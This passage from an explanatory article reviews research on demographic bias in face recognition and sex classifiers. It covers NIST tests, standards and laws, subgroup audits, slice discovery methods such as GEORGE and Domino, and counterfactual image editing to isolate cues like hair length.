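Kurz and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from social conventions about appearance and probably not from biology. The table doesn't support such a general claim. The algorithm searched many combinations for ones with no gap, and some would probably come close to zero by luck. A stricter test would apply the chosen combination to new people. The researchers did test each matcher's ten best combinations on the other matcher. All ten of ArcFace's made FaceNet fairer by their measure, and eight of FaceNet's ten made ArcFace fairer, but the gap usually didn't disappear.

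The requirements also fit the conclusion poorly. Black hair and corpulence are not conventions about how women should look, and excluding people with black hair removes most East Asian people. The attributes that best fit the theory, including make-up, lipstick, earrings and wavy hair, formed one group. Requiring their absence made ArcFace much less fair, though only 25,041 same-person pairs remained. With FaceNet, the gap closed mainly because men's error rate rose by 7.6 percentage points, while women's fell by only 1.7.

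### Does balancing explain the gap away?

If the gap disappears when women and men show the same amount of their faces, one could argue that the matcher isn't biased, since photographs of women show less of the face on average. The word "illusion" in the title of Kurz and colleagues' paper suggests this view. The distinction also matters in practice, because a developer who blames the training data will spend money on collecting more photographs of women, and the experiments with sex-balanced training suggest that this wouldn't close the gap.

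The other view is that the difference in accuracy still matters, because women will go on wearing their hair as they do. A traveller rejected by a gate is not helped by knowing that it would have accepted her with a different haircut. The balanced sets in the hairstyle study also contained only 9% of the photographs of black women in MORPH and 6% of those of white women, because the hair in each had to cover nearly the same area as some clean-shaven man's. Equal accuracy on these photographs is therefore little evidence of equal accuracy on the rest.

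Albiero and colleagues described both positions in 2021 and took no side, except to say that knowing the cause should help developers build better matchers. The two positions address different questions. The unbalanced comparison estimates how often a system will fail the women who use it, which an operator needs to know. The balanced comparison estimates what gap would remain if women and men wore their hair alike, which helps a developer decide what to work on. Finding the cause doesn't lower the failure rate, but it does suggest remedies, such as training matchers to cope with faces that hair partly covers, which Albiero and colleagues propose. Asking people to pull back their hair for the photograph might also help, but the inconvenience would fall mostly on women.

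### What NIST measures

NIST's 2019 report is far larger than any of these studies. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police files, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. For most algorithms and collections, women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Women often had more false non-matches too, but there were so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues make no general claim. Differences between regions of birth were larger, and some countries had up to 100 times as many false matches as others.

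The report compares groups by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It lists "Analyze cause and effect" among the things NIST did not do. NIST also did not try to relate errors to skin tone or any other visible feature, partly because software for labelling such features may itself work better for some groups than for others. The hairstyle study had this problem. Its software recognised 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men as clean-shaven, but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven black men. The software reported facial hair in 90% of the black men's photographs, but correcting for these mistakes would put the share closer to 70%.

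Grother and colleagues also criticise academic studies for comparing false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate instead of a fixed threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise false match rates hides the groups' difference in false matches, which is larger than their difference in false non-matches.

NIST still tests algorithms by demographic group. *FRTE Demographics*, its running results page, sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. It reports the best and worst false match rates across two sexes, five age groups and five regions of birth, and the ratio of women's false match rate to men's, averaged over the 25 combinations of age and region. The summary of false non-matches lists only the best and worst regions, so it has no figure for women. The page does not break down results by hair, beard, glasses or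 headscarf.

The page attributes false matches mainly to "anatomic similarity of the faces", though too few training images of a group can also contribute. It attributes false non-matches to poor photographs, such as those taken with the camera at the wrong height for a tall person. It does not mention hair, although the studies above found that hair affects both kinds of error. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persisted in the results available that September.

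Police usually search for one face among many, which gives more opportunities for a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test of such searches with a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. With one algorithm, searches for women who were not in the database returned a false match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women as for European women.

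NIST points out that part of this difference comes from the make-up of the database. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances of resembling somebody of her own sex and region. If most false matches occur within such groups, a difference of about 60 times would remain after accounting for this. The test does not show whether hairstyles contributed to it.

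### Standards and laws

The same NIST document says that an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires testers to summarise differences between demographic groups with two numbers. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and approaches 1 as the errors concentrate in one group. The other divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

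worst rate / (rate 1 × rate 2 × … × rate n)^(1/n)

*Example: if four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 16 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the geometric mean is 2 and the result is 8.*

Both numbers summarize differences between demographic groups, so a tester can report them without considering hairstyle. The arithmetic works for any set of groups, so a tester could also calculate them for people with short hair, long hair and headscarves.

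Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It covers high-risk systems, including those that identify people remotely by their faces, but not those that only confirm a claimed identity. Developers must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. The data must also represent the people the system will be used on and reflect the setting where it will operate. A regulator could reasonably argue that these requirements cover headscarves or common hairstyles, but the article doesn't mention such features or require error rates by cue. Under the act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, for uses such as this one, to December 2027 at the latest.

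On 4 November 2026, the British government announced new rules for police use of facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the technology must be independently tested for bias by age, gender or race. A new watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The government will also write a legal code of practice for the police and another for private companies such as shops.

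These plans also require testing by demographic group and not by visual cue. The Home Office says it has independently tested a new algorithm for searching stored images, which forces can begin using in 2027, and that the test proved it "highly accurate and without bias". The announcement gives no error rates, threshold or group sizes, so readers can't judge how large a difference between groups the test could have missed. It also doesn't mention hair or head coverings, though the code of practice could still require police forces to test for their effects.

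## Searching the test data for failing subgroups

An audit can divide people more finely than by age, sex and region. If the images are labelled for glasses or make-up, or a program can measure their blur, the auditor can combine these features with race or age and compare results across the groups. Other methods search for failing subgroups that nobody has named.

### Crossing demographics with visible conditions

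In August 2026, Aslam and colleagues published CIFA, an audit procedure for face classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Measure accuracy in each demographic group and, separately, under each visible condition, such as poor lighting.
2. Divide the test images into cells, each with one combination of features, such as one race, age band, level of lighting and level of image quality.
3. Drop the cells with too few images and rank the rest by accuracy.
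4. Retrain the model with a remedy and measure the same cells again.

For CelebA, the conditions came from existing labels for blur, glasses, hats, facial hair and make-up. For FairFace and UTKFace, a program measured the brightness and sharpness of each image and sorted the results into low, medium and high. The audits of those two datasets could therefore detect a shortcut based on hair or make-up only by accident.

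The researchers trained two networks to predict recorded sex, a ResNet-50 and a newer design called ViT-B/16.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, everyone | ResNet-50, worst cell | ViT-B/16, everyone | ViT-B/16, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 65.91% | 93.67% | 74.19% |
| FairFace | 92.78% | 71.74% | 93.04% | 71.43% |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 91.43% | 98.73% | 90.57% |

The CelebA ranking must have left out at least one subgroup that scored worse than any it listed. The worst cell in the ranking scored 91.43%, but ResNet-50 was right about only 89.31% of the blurry photographs. A group's accuracy is an average over its parts, so at least one part of the blurry group scored 89.31% or less. Either the procedure dropped the worse cells for being too small, or the cells didn't take blur into account.

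The remedies were varying the lighting and quality of the training images, showing the network rare cells more often, giving them more weight in the loss, and using group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Remedy | UTKFace, everyone | UTKFace, worst cell | FairFace, worst cell | CelebA, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.34% | 65.91% | 71.74% | 91.43% |
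| Varied images | 93.21% | 70.97% | 74.29% | 91.43% |
| Rare cells shown more often | 92.36% | 69.05% | 71.74% | 91.43% |
| Both of the above | 93.17% | 70.97% | 68.57% | 91.43% |
| Rare cells weighted more | 92.70% | 74.19% | 74.29% | 92.45% |
| Rare cells shown more often and weighted more | 92.13% | 70.45% | 70.97% | 88.68% |
| Group DRO | 89.41% | 72.73% | 70.97% | 89.62% |

Giving rare cells extra weight worked best or tied for best on all three datasets with ResNet-50, but it did not help ViT-B/16's worst cell on FairFace. Varied images worked best for that cell, raising accuracy from 71.43% to 77.42%. On UTKFace, ViT-B/16 did best with group DRO, at 78.57%.

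Group DRO narrowed ResNet-50's gap between overall and worst-cell accuracy on UTKFace the most, from 26.43 points to 16.68. But almost a third of that improvement came from a 2.93-point fall in overall accuracy rather than from higher accuracy in the worst cell.

### How few images the worst cells may hold

Aslam and colleagues don't state the minimum cell size, but the smallest cell that can produce 65.91% has 44 images, 29 of them classified correctly. If the cell was that small, a 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on such people runs from about 51% to 78%. The group DRO result, 72.73%, would then mean 32 correct images, so the remedy may have corrected only three more.

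The lowest score for any cell was 65.91% before the extra weighting and 74.19% after it. If the cells had fewer than 370 images, these scores came from different cells, because 65.91% requires a multiple of 44 images and 74.19% requires a multiple of 31. The original worst cell must then have improved to at least 74.19%, but the paper doesn't give its new score. The researchers also trained every model with a single random seed, so some of the differences between remedies may be due to chance.

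### Why the worst of many cells looks too bad

The lowest score among many cells tends to understate the model's true accuracy in that cell, even if each score on its own is a fair estimate. Suppose a model is right 92.34% of the time in each of 100 cells, and each cell has 44 test images. Some cells will contain more than their share of difficult images by chance. The worst cell will typically have 36 correct answers out of 44, or 82%, and the audit will report a gap of ten points even though the model is equally accurate in every cell.

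Fine divisions produce a lot of cells. Besides the seven race groups of Kärkkäinen and Joo, FairFace has nine age bands, which *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) lists. With three levels of lighting and three of image quality, the number of cells is:

7 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 567

If the test set contained a tenth of FairFace's 108,501 images, the average cell would have about 19 images. Merging the ages into five broader bands would still leave 315 cells.

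Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways to summarise differences between groups, including the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups. They split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six measures exaggerated the differences, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats people less equally by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

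For one of the measures, the variance, the size of the error is known exactly:

expected variance of the measured accuracies = variance of the true accuracies + average sampling variance

*Example: in 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, although the true one is zero.*

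An auditor can estimate the variance due to chance and subtract it. Aslam and colleagues report a standard deviation of 7.97 points between UTKFace cells for ResNet-50. If every cell had 44 images, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.0 points, and the correction would leave √(7.97² − 4.0²) = 6.9 points. Most of the variation between cells therefore seems to be real, even if the lowest score exaggerates how bad the worst cell is.

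The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, redraws the test data at random many times and repeats the calculation each time. But redrawing adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the test data. When Lum and colleagues simulated groups with equal true accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value in 1,000 attempts. Intervals that corrected for both rounds contained it between 93.0% and 99.7% of the time across four scenarios.

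*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain:

significant excess = distance from zero to the confidence interval for the gap, or zero if the interval includes zero

*Example: if the interval for a gap runs from 14 to 41 points, the significant excess is 14 points.*

Those are roughly the numbers for the UTKFace cell if it had 44 images. An auditor who looked at 100 cells should also use a wider interval, because a cell could easily look bad by chance. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the 100 cells leaves an excess of about 8 points. The model probably does worse on the people in this cell, but the evidence supports a much smaller gap than 26 points.

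Very small groups can't provide conclusive evidence of bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a result must be to count as evidence at each group size. For example, a model that rejects half of all applicants will reject all four members of a group by chance about once in 16 times, or about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are also unreliable for extremely small groups and argues for tests that adapt to group size.

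Dropping small cells avoids these errors, but Lum and colleagues object that it can further marginalise people who are already underrepresented in the data. If an auditor keeps the cells and reports a significant excess of zero, readers may take the zero as evidence of equal treatment. The auditor can avoid both problems by listing the small cells with their sizes and intervals and marking them as undecided.

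### When a low score points to a shortcut

A low score in a cell, like a gap between demographic groups, can have causes other than a shortcut. Blur, for example, removes information from a face. UTKFace also includes newborn babies, whose sex is hard to tell from a photograph, and annotators may have mislabelled some of them. Aslam and colleagues don't report which combination of features formed each worst cell, so readers can't check these explanations.

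A subgroup can also score well when the classifier relies on a shortcut. The researchers defined the cells they used for retraining by race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories, but not sex, so a cell can contain both women and men. Suppose a classifier treats make-up as a sign of being female, and a cell contains 80 men and 20 women, none wearing make-up. If the classifier is right about all the men and half the women, its accuracy on the cell is 90%, which wouldn't stand out as a failure.

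Splitting the cell by sex would help show whether make-up works as a shortcut or poor image quality causes the errors. If make-up is a shortcut, wearing it should make women easier to classify and men harder, whereas poor image quality would more often lower accuracy for both. Aslam and colleagues calculated false-positive and false-negative rates, which separate errors on women from errors on men, but they used only accuracy in their comparisons. Even if make-up raised accuracy for women and lowered it for men, that wouldn't prove it was the cue, since women who wear it may also have longer hair.

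### Subgroups that nobody has named

A slice is a subset of the test data whose images share some property, such as short hair. Slice discovery methods look for slices on which a model does badly, without needing labels for the property. Most follow these steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it wasn't trained on, and record its mistakes.
2. Embed the images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers.
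3. Cluster the images by their embeddings and often also by the classifier's mistakes.
4. Describe what the images in each cluster have in common.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters each class's images separately, using embeddings from the classifier itself. For example, it would divide images of blond people into several clusters. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, then searches for small ones it may have missed, because failing groups are often rare. Finally, it trains a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters in place of group labels.

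The researchers give a good reason to expect useful clusters. If blond men and blond women had the same distribution of internal features, the classifier would be equally accurate for both, since its last layer uses only those features. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that their features differ. But a clustering algorithm can still group the images by some other difference, such as lighting.

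GEORGE had only limited success with blond men in CelebA. The cluster that best matched them contained 88% of the blond men in the training set, but they made up only 14% of its images. The training set has 1,387 blond men, so the cluster mixed about 1,200 of them with some 7,500 blond women. Accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%, compared with 40.3% on the true worst group. An auditor would still have learned that something was wrong, because 56.7% is far below the overall accuracy of 95.7%.

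Embeddings from BiT, a network trained on a very large collection of general images, worked much better. In the best-matching cluster, 93% of the images showed blond men, and the cluster included 68% of all blond men. But on the other datasets, the classifier's own features gave better results. Auditors therefore can't tell which embeddings will reveal a failing group unless they already know what that group looks like.

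GEORGE also found a group that the researchers hadn't specified. In pictures of skin lesions, 48% of the benign cases included a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign pictures without a patch into two groups, one of which contained mostly lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The classifier did worse on these lesions, but that may be because they are harder to judge.

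### Domino and the use of text

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP gives a picture and a matching text similar embeddings, so a program can compare clusters of images with words. Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several slices, and looks for slices that make the following product large for the images in them:

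size of the slice × fit of the embedding × (fit of the true label × fit of the prediction)^γ

*Example: with γ = 0, the algorithm groups images only by what they look like. With a large γ, it mostly keeps different kinds of mistake apart, such as blond people classified as dark-haired and dark-haired people classified as blond.*

To describe a slice, the program averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For a slice of blond men, the subtraction should remove most of what blond people have in common and leave something close to "man".

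Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known failing slices, using faces, other photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The models included real networks and simulations with planted errors. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the exact name of the slice or a synonym first in roughly 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

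Its advantage didn't extend to the slices most relevant to shortcuts, where the label correlated with another feature in the training data. For those, sorting images only by their true label and the model's answer worked better. This is probably because a shortcut concentrates a model's mistakes on images where the shortcut feature conflicts with the label, so a group of images with the same label and the same wrong answer contains many of them. An auditor can make these groups in minutes and should probably look at them first.

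Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino, which they developed, can give developers a false sense of security. Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices in their tests, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no failing subgroup.

### Keywords for the mistakes

Another approach starts with words. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, call theirs Bias-to-Text. A captioning model describes the images of one class that the classifier got wrong, and a program extracts up to 20 common keywords. CLIP then scores each keyword:

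keyword score = average similarity to the misclassified images − average similarity to the correctly classified images

*Example: for blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.06, "player" 0.35, "face" −0.28 and "actress" −1.63.*

A positive score means the word fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. The score filters out words like "face" that fit nearly every image. All five captioning models the researchers tried produced the keyword "man" for CelebA. The researchers then had CLIP sort the training images into men and others, and used these groups in place of sex labels for group DRO. The table compares the two studies' accuracy on the worst-performing CelebA group.

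| Groups used in training | Sohoni and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 40.3% | 47.7% |
| GEORGE, classifier's own features | 53.7% | 54.9% |
| GEORGE, BiT features | 87.3% | not tested |
| Bias-to-Text | not tested | 90.4% |
| True sex labels | 89.3% | 90.0% |

Bias-to-Text did about as well as the true labels. It also picked out blond men more accurately than Domino, which Kim and colleagues limited to two slices per class. This comparison favours the method that uses words, because CLIP can easily sort faces by apparent sex once an auditor has the word "man", whereas a clustering algorithm has to find that division among many others.

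The method works only if captions mention the feature that matters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that captions may be uninformative for unusual images, such as medical scans. In sex classification, a caption is also unlikely to mention that a woman isn't wearing make-up. If the captioning model also relies on hair length, it may describe a short-haired woman as a man. The keyword for misclassified women would then be "man", which suggests that both models make the same mistake but doesn't show why.

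### Whether people can use the slices

Most slice discovery methods leave the final interpretation to a person. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works with 15 computer science students. The model was a ResNet-18 that detected objects in everyday photographs. For each slice, the students saw the top 20 images and described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly. The slices came from Domino, from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's mistakes.

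The researchers then looked for new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

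Only Domino did significantly better than a random selection of mistakes. Three of the students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, including one that showed broccoli on pizza.

Descriptions of slices that were easy to summarise were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select failures from within a group. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 women in hats, the same rate as for everyone else. An algorithm that shows 20 of the 50 failures will give the impression that hats cause mistakes.

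The study was small, and none of its tasks involved classifying faces. Face slices could be easier to describe, because people easily notice hair and glasses, or harder, because faces differ in many ways at once. Either way, the remedy is to collect new images that fit the description, including ones the model gets right, and measure accuracy on them. If the auditor tests several descriptions, the results need the same allowance for multiple comparisons as the cells in CIFA.

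### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods rely more on words or written records. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words that most strongly activate one of a classifier's outputs, without using the classifier's training data. CLIP then finds the dataset images that match those words. *DEXTER* outperformed earlier methods on the worst CelebA slice and roughly matched them on Waterbirds.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a label. It forms slices only from misclassified images. The researchers measured success by how many of the ten most typical images in a slice belonged to a known failing group. On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE scored up to about 65 percentage points higher than GEORGE. But slices made only of mistakes don't show how often the model is right about similar images, so they need the same follow-up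 test as those in the student experiment.

Two other methods build a comparison into the search. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses written reports and patient records as well as medical images. It counts a feature as a source of failure only if, among images with the same true label, the error rate is much higher with the feature than without it. *GH-ESD* (2025) covers models that locate objects in an image. It proposes explanations for the failures and tests them statistically instead of relying on clusters alone.

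*GH-ESD* also criticises the usual tests for slice discovery, including CelebA and Waterbirds, as simplified. Researchers have known since 2019 that blond men are the failing group in CelebA, so a method that finds them may have been tuned to do so. Success on CelebA is therefore only modest evidence that the method would find an unknown problem, such as a classifier's reliance on hair length.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that even a correctly described slice shows only which images a model fails on, not which cue is behind the failures. A slice of blond men, for example, doesn't reveal whether the classifier responded to their beards, their short hair or the shape of their faces. Achara and colleagues instead cluster maps of the image regions that contributed to the model's answers.

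## Changing one visible feature at a time

To find out which cue causes a classifier's mistakes, an auditor can edit a photograph of a woman to lengthen her hair, change nothing else and run the classifier again. If the answer changes, hair length is the reason, because nothing else differs between the two pictures. Comparing different women can't establish this, since those with short hair may also differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded.

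The average effect of a cue is the mean difference in the model's output over n such pairs:

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [f(image i with the cue) − f(image i without the cue)]

*Example: if longer hair raises the probability of "female" by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in three pairs, the average effect is 0.27.*

Here f is the model's output, which can be a score, or 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

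The model from the two-cue example was equally accurate for women and men, so an audit by sex found no gap. But changing a person's hair from short to long raises the model's probability of "female" by an average of 76 percentage points, while changing the face reading from male to female raises it by only 22. The model's shortcut is to rely more on hair than on the face.

If f measures mistakes, opposite effects can cancel out. Longer hair makes this model right about women and wrong about men, so the average effect is zero when there are equal numbers of each. An auditor can avoid this by using the model's score as f or by reporting each sex separately. Some studies instead count flips, the pairs in which the model's answer changes. Flips can't cancel out, but they don't show the direction of the effect.

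### Grids of matched faces

Muthukumar and colleagues changed skin tone in real portraits but knew of no convincing way to change hair. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, got round this by generating the faces. They used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. Small changes to the numbers alter the face gradually, so a feature such as hair length corresponds roughly to a direction in which to move. The method works as follows:

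1. Generate 5,000 random faces and have people rate each one for sex, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up and smiling.
2. For each feature, fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the face's numbers. The model's coefficients give the direction in which the predicted rating rises fastest.
3. Adjust each direction so that moving along it leaves the predictions for the other features unchanged. Without this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
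4. Start from a random face on the borderline for each feature and generate eight versions of it, covering every combination of male or female, pale or dark skin, and short or medium-length hair.
5. Have people rate every version, including how real it looks.
6. Run the classifiers and compare their answers with the ratings.

The fourth step uses this formula:

new face = starting face + Σ over features k of [c_k / (v_k · n_k)] × v_k

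*Example: if v · n is 0.8 and the predicted rating should rise by 1.7, the face moves 1.7 / 0.8 = 2.1 units along v.*

In the formula, n_k is the original direction for feature k, v_k is the adjusted direction scaled to length one, and c_k is the desired change in the linear model's prediction. Because v_k is perpendicular to the original directions of all the other features, a step towards longer hair doesn't change the predicted skin colour.

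The researchers made 1,000 of these grids, or 8,000 images. Five people made each judgement, which came to 520,000 ratings for both sets of faces. The ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total. The researchers then removed faces that looked fake or whose sex, skin colour or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713. Removing children and teenagers left 5,335.

### Hair length mattered and skin tone did not

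Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks to classify sex, one on CelebA and one on FairFace. Both did far worse on the dark-skinned women in the *Gender Shades* portraits than on anyone else, as the commercial products had.

On the generated faces, both networks still made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. But skin tone made no consistent difference among faces of the same sex and hair length. To adjust for features that had changed by accident, the researchers also fitted a logistic regression that predicted mistakes from 17 yes-or-no descriptions of each face. When they ranked the descriptions by the size of their coefficients, short and long hair came fifth and sixth, behind facial hair and sex, and dark and light skin came last.

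The likely explanation for the contrast is that hair length and skin colour go together in the parliamentary portraits. According to the researchers, almost no light-skinned women in them have short hair, so a classifier that struggles with short hair seems to struggle with dark skin. (Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46% of the light-skinned women in a similar set as short-haired, so the two teams must have drawn the line at different lengths.)

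The two analyses lead to different remedies. The portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the experiment suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, along with more children and teenagers and possibly older people.

The skin tone result is narrower than it looks because people did not rate facial structure. StyleGAN2 also tended to generate white faces, so some of the dark-skinned faces may have been white faces with darker skin. If classifiers have trouble with the facial structure of some Black women, as Krishnan and colleagues suggest, this experiment could fail to detect it. Such trouble would also fit the gap that remained when Muthukumar and colleagues cropped out the hair. The experiment may understate the effect of hair length, since it compared short hair only with medium-length hair.

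### Edits that change too much

A generator learns from photographs, so it picks up the same correlations as the classifier it is supposed to test. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, StyleGAN2 often added a beard. They suspect that longer hair didn't produce more mistakes on men because the beard gave the classifier another cue that the face was male. When they made dark-skinned faces look female, the generator tended to add earrings, which could have helped the classifiers label dark-skinned women correctly and hidden an effect of skin tone.

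The regression could adjust for beards, which people had rated, but not for earrings, which nobody had rated. An auditor who notices such a change can add it to the ratings and repeat the analysis, but the method can't correct for changes that nobody notices.

Raters can also introduce errors. A generated face has no true sex, so the researchers labelled each face by the raters' judgement, even when they had meant to generate the opposite sex. If raters also rely on hair, their labels will hide some of the classifier's mistakes, as annotators' labels can for real photographs. Removing ambiguous faces hides more of these mistakes, because the short-haired women who remain are those whose other features look most clearly female. Both problems would make hair length seem to affect the classifier less than it does.

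Edited images can also contain small flaws that people overlook but that affect a classifier's output. Asking people whether each face looked real removed the obvious fakes, but the remaining images may still contain such flaws.

Newer editors work on real photographs and take written instructions, such as "give her a bob". Most use diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors on about a million images and found an average of about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Flux-Dev, a weak editor, raised the average by making more than 60, while the other five made between 14 and 28. Several editors gave people straight or brown hair when asked only for a bob.

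The errors were also unequal across groups. Nano Banana, a Google editor, made 32 unrequested changes per 100 hair instructions for dark-skinned men and at most 15 for any other group. In an audit that used it, hairstyles could appear to affect a classifier more for dark-skinned men only because their pictures had changed in more ways. Some of the difference may come from the measurement. Nair and colleagues had a language model list each person's features before and after the edit, and its lists agreed with human ones only about 80% of the time. The eight kinds of feature also included beards and moustaches, which gave men more features to change, but not make-up.

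Editing a photograph to change a person's apparent sex can also change their make-up. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited 720 CelebA photographs to change apparent sex and found that the editor tended to remove make-up from women. Rejecting every such picture would have left too few, so they told their five annotators to accept changes in make-up, along with changes to nine features such as the jawline and facial hair. Even then, a majority of the annotators accepted only 230 pairs of original and edited photographs. A second group of annotators agreed that about 97% of these pairs showed the intended sex and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in about 96%. The pairs are therefore good evidence about the combined effect of sex and make-up, but they can't separate the two.

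A generator may also be unable to produce the pictures an auditor needs most. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an editor trained on CelebA. When it makes a woman look male, it removes her make-up but keeps her long hair, because the dataset includes long-haired men. It also tends not to add a beard to a woman when asked. The paper presents this as a strength because the pictures stay plausible, but it is a weakness for an audit, since a bearded woman is the kind of conflicting case that would reveal a shortcut.

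### Hair length in a hair-colour classifier

Jung and colleagues also changed hair length in CelebA test photographs and ran classifiers trained to recognise blond hair on them. The table compares standard training with two other methods. Counterfactual pairing trains the network to represent the male and female versions of a person in the same way. Counterfactual knowledge distillation does too, but it makes the network copy the average of the two representations from an ordinary network. The last column gives the largest violation of equalised odds between women and men.

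| Training | Answers changed by editing sex | Answers changed by editing hair length | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

Pairing made the network much less sensitive to sex but more sensitive to hair length, and the gap between women and men grew. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with backgrounds and objects. Jung and colleagues also prove that if a classifier's answer doesn't depend on a person's apparent sex, its sensitivity to correlated features such as hair length sets an upper limit on its gap. A developer who tested only edits of sex would have chosen the pairing method, which had the largest gap of the three methods.

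Not every flip in the third column is a fault. Longer hair shows more of its colour, so a good classifier might reasonably change an uncertain answer. Some answers may also change only because editing disturbed the picture. The comparison between the three networks is more reliable than any single figure, because all three were tested on the same edits.

### Which cues sway multimodal models

Recent studies apply the method to multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 photographs of people at work and made ten versions of each, editing the face to show a different combination of race and sex while keeping the clothes and background. When they checked the 480 edited images, 97.9% showed the intended race and sex, though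 they acknowledge that some edits also changed hair, expression or apparent age.

The models favoured men when asked which of two versions of a person earned more, and women when asked whom they would feel safer approaching. For income, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices between two groups were on average 43 percentage points away from an even split, so it typically picked the same group about 93% of the time. Even a slight preference can produce this result if it is consistent, because the model has to choose one group each time.

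*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, June 2026) covers far more cues. The researchers generated 500 faces with plain backgrounds and neutral expressions, then used Nano Banana to make about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time. They showed 15,726 of the images to six openly available models and asked them to choose between pairs of words such as "honest" and "fraudulent" or "wealthy" and "poor". Each model answered every question 12 times per image, with the words in different orders. They measured a feature's effect as the change in how often the model picked the favourable word.

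| Changed feature | Average effect, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clothing | +4.6 |
| Facial hair | +4.2 |
| Make-up | +3.7 |
| Glasses | +3.5 |
| Hair length or colour | +0.5 |
| Hats and headscarves | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Acne, scars and other skin marks | −2.0 |
| Hairstyle | −2.3 |

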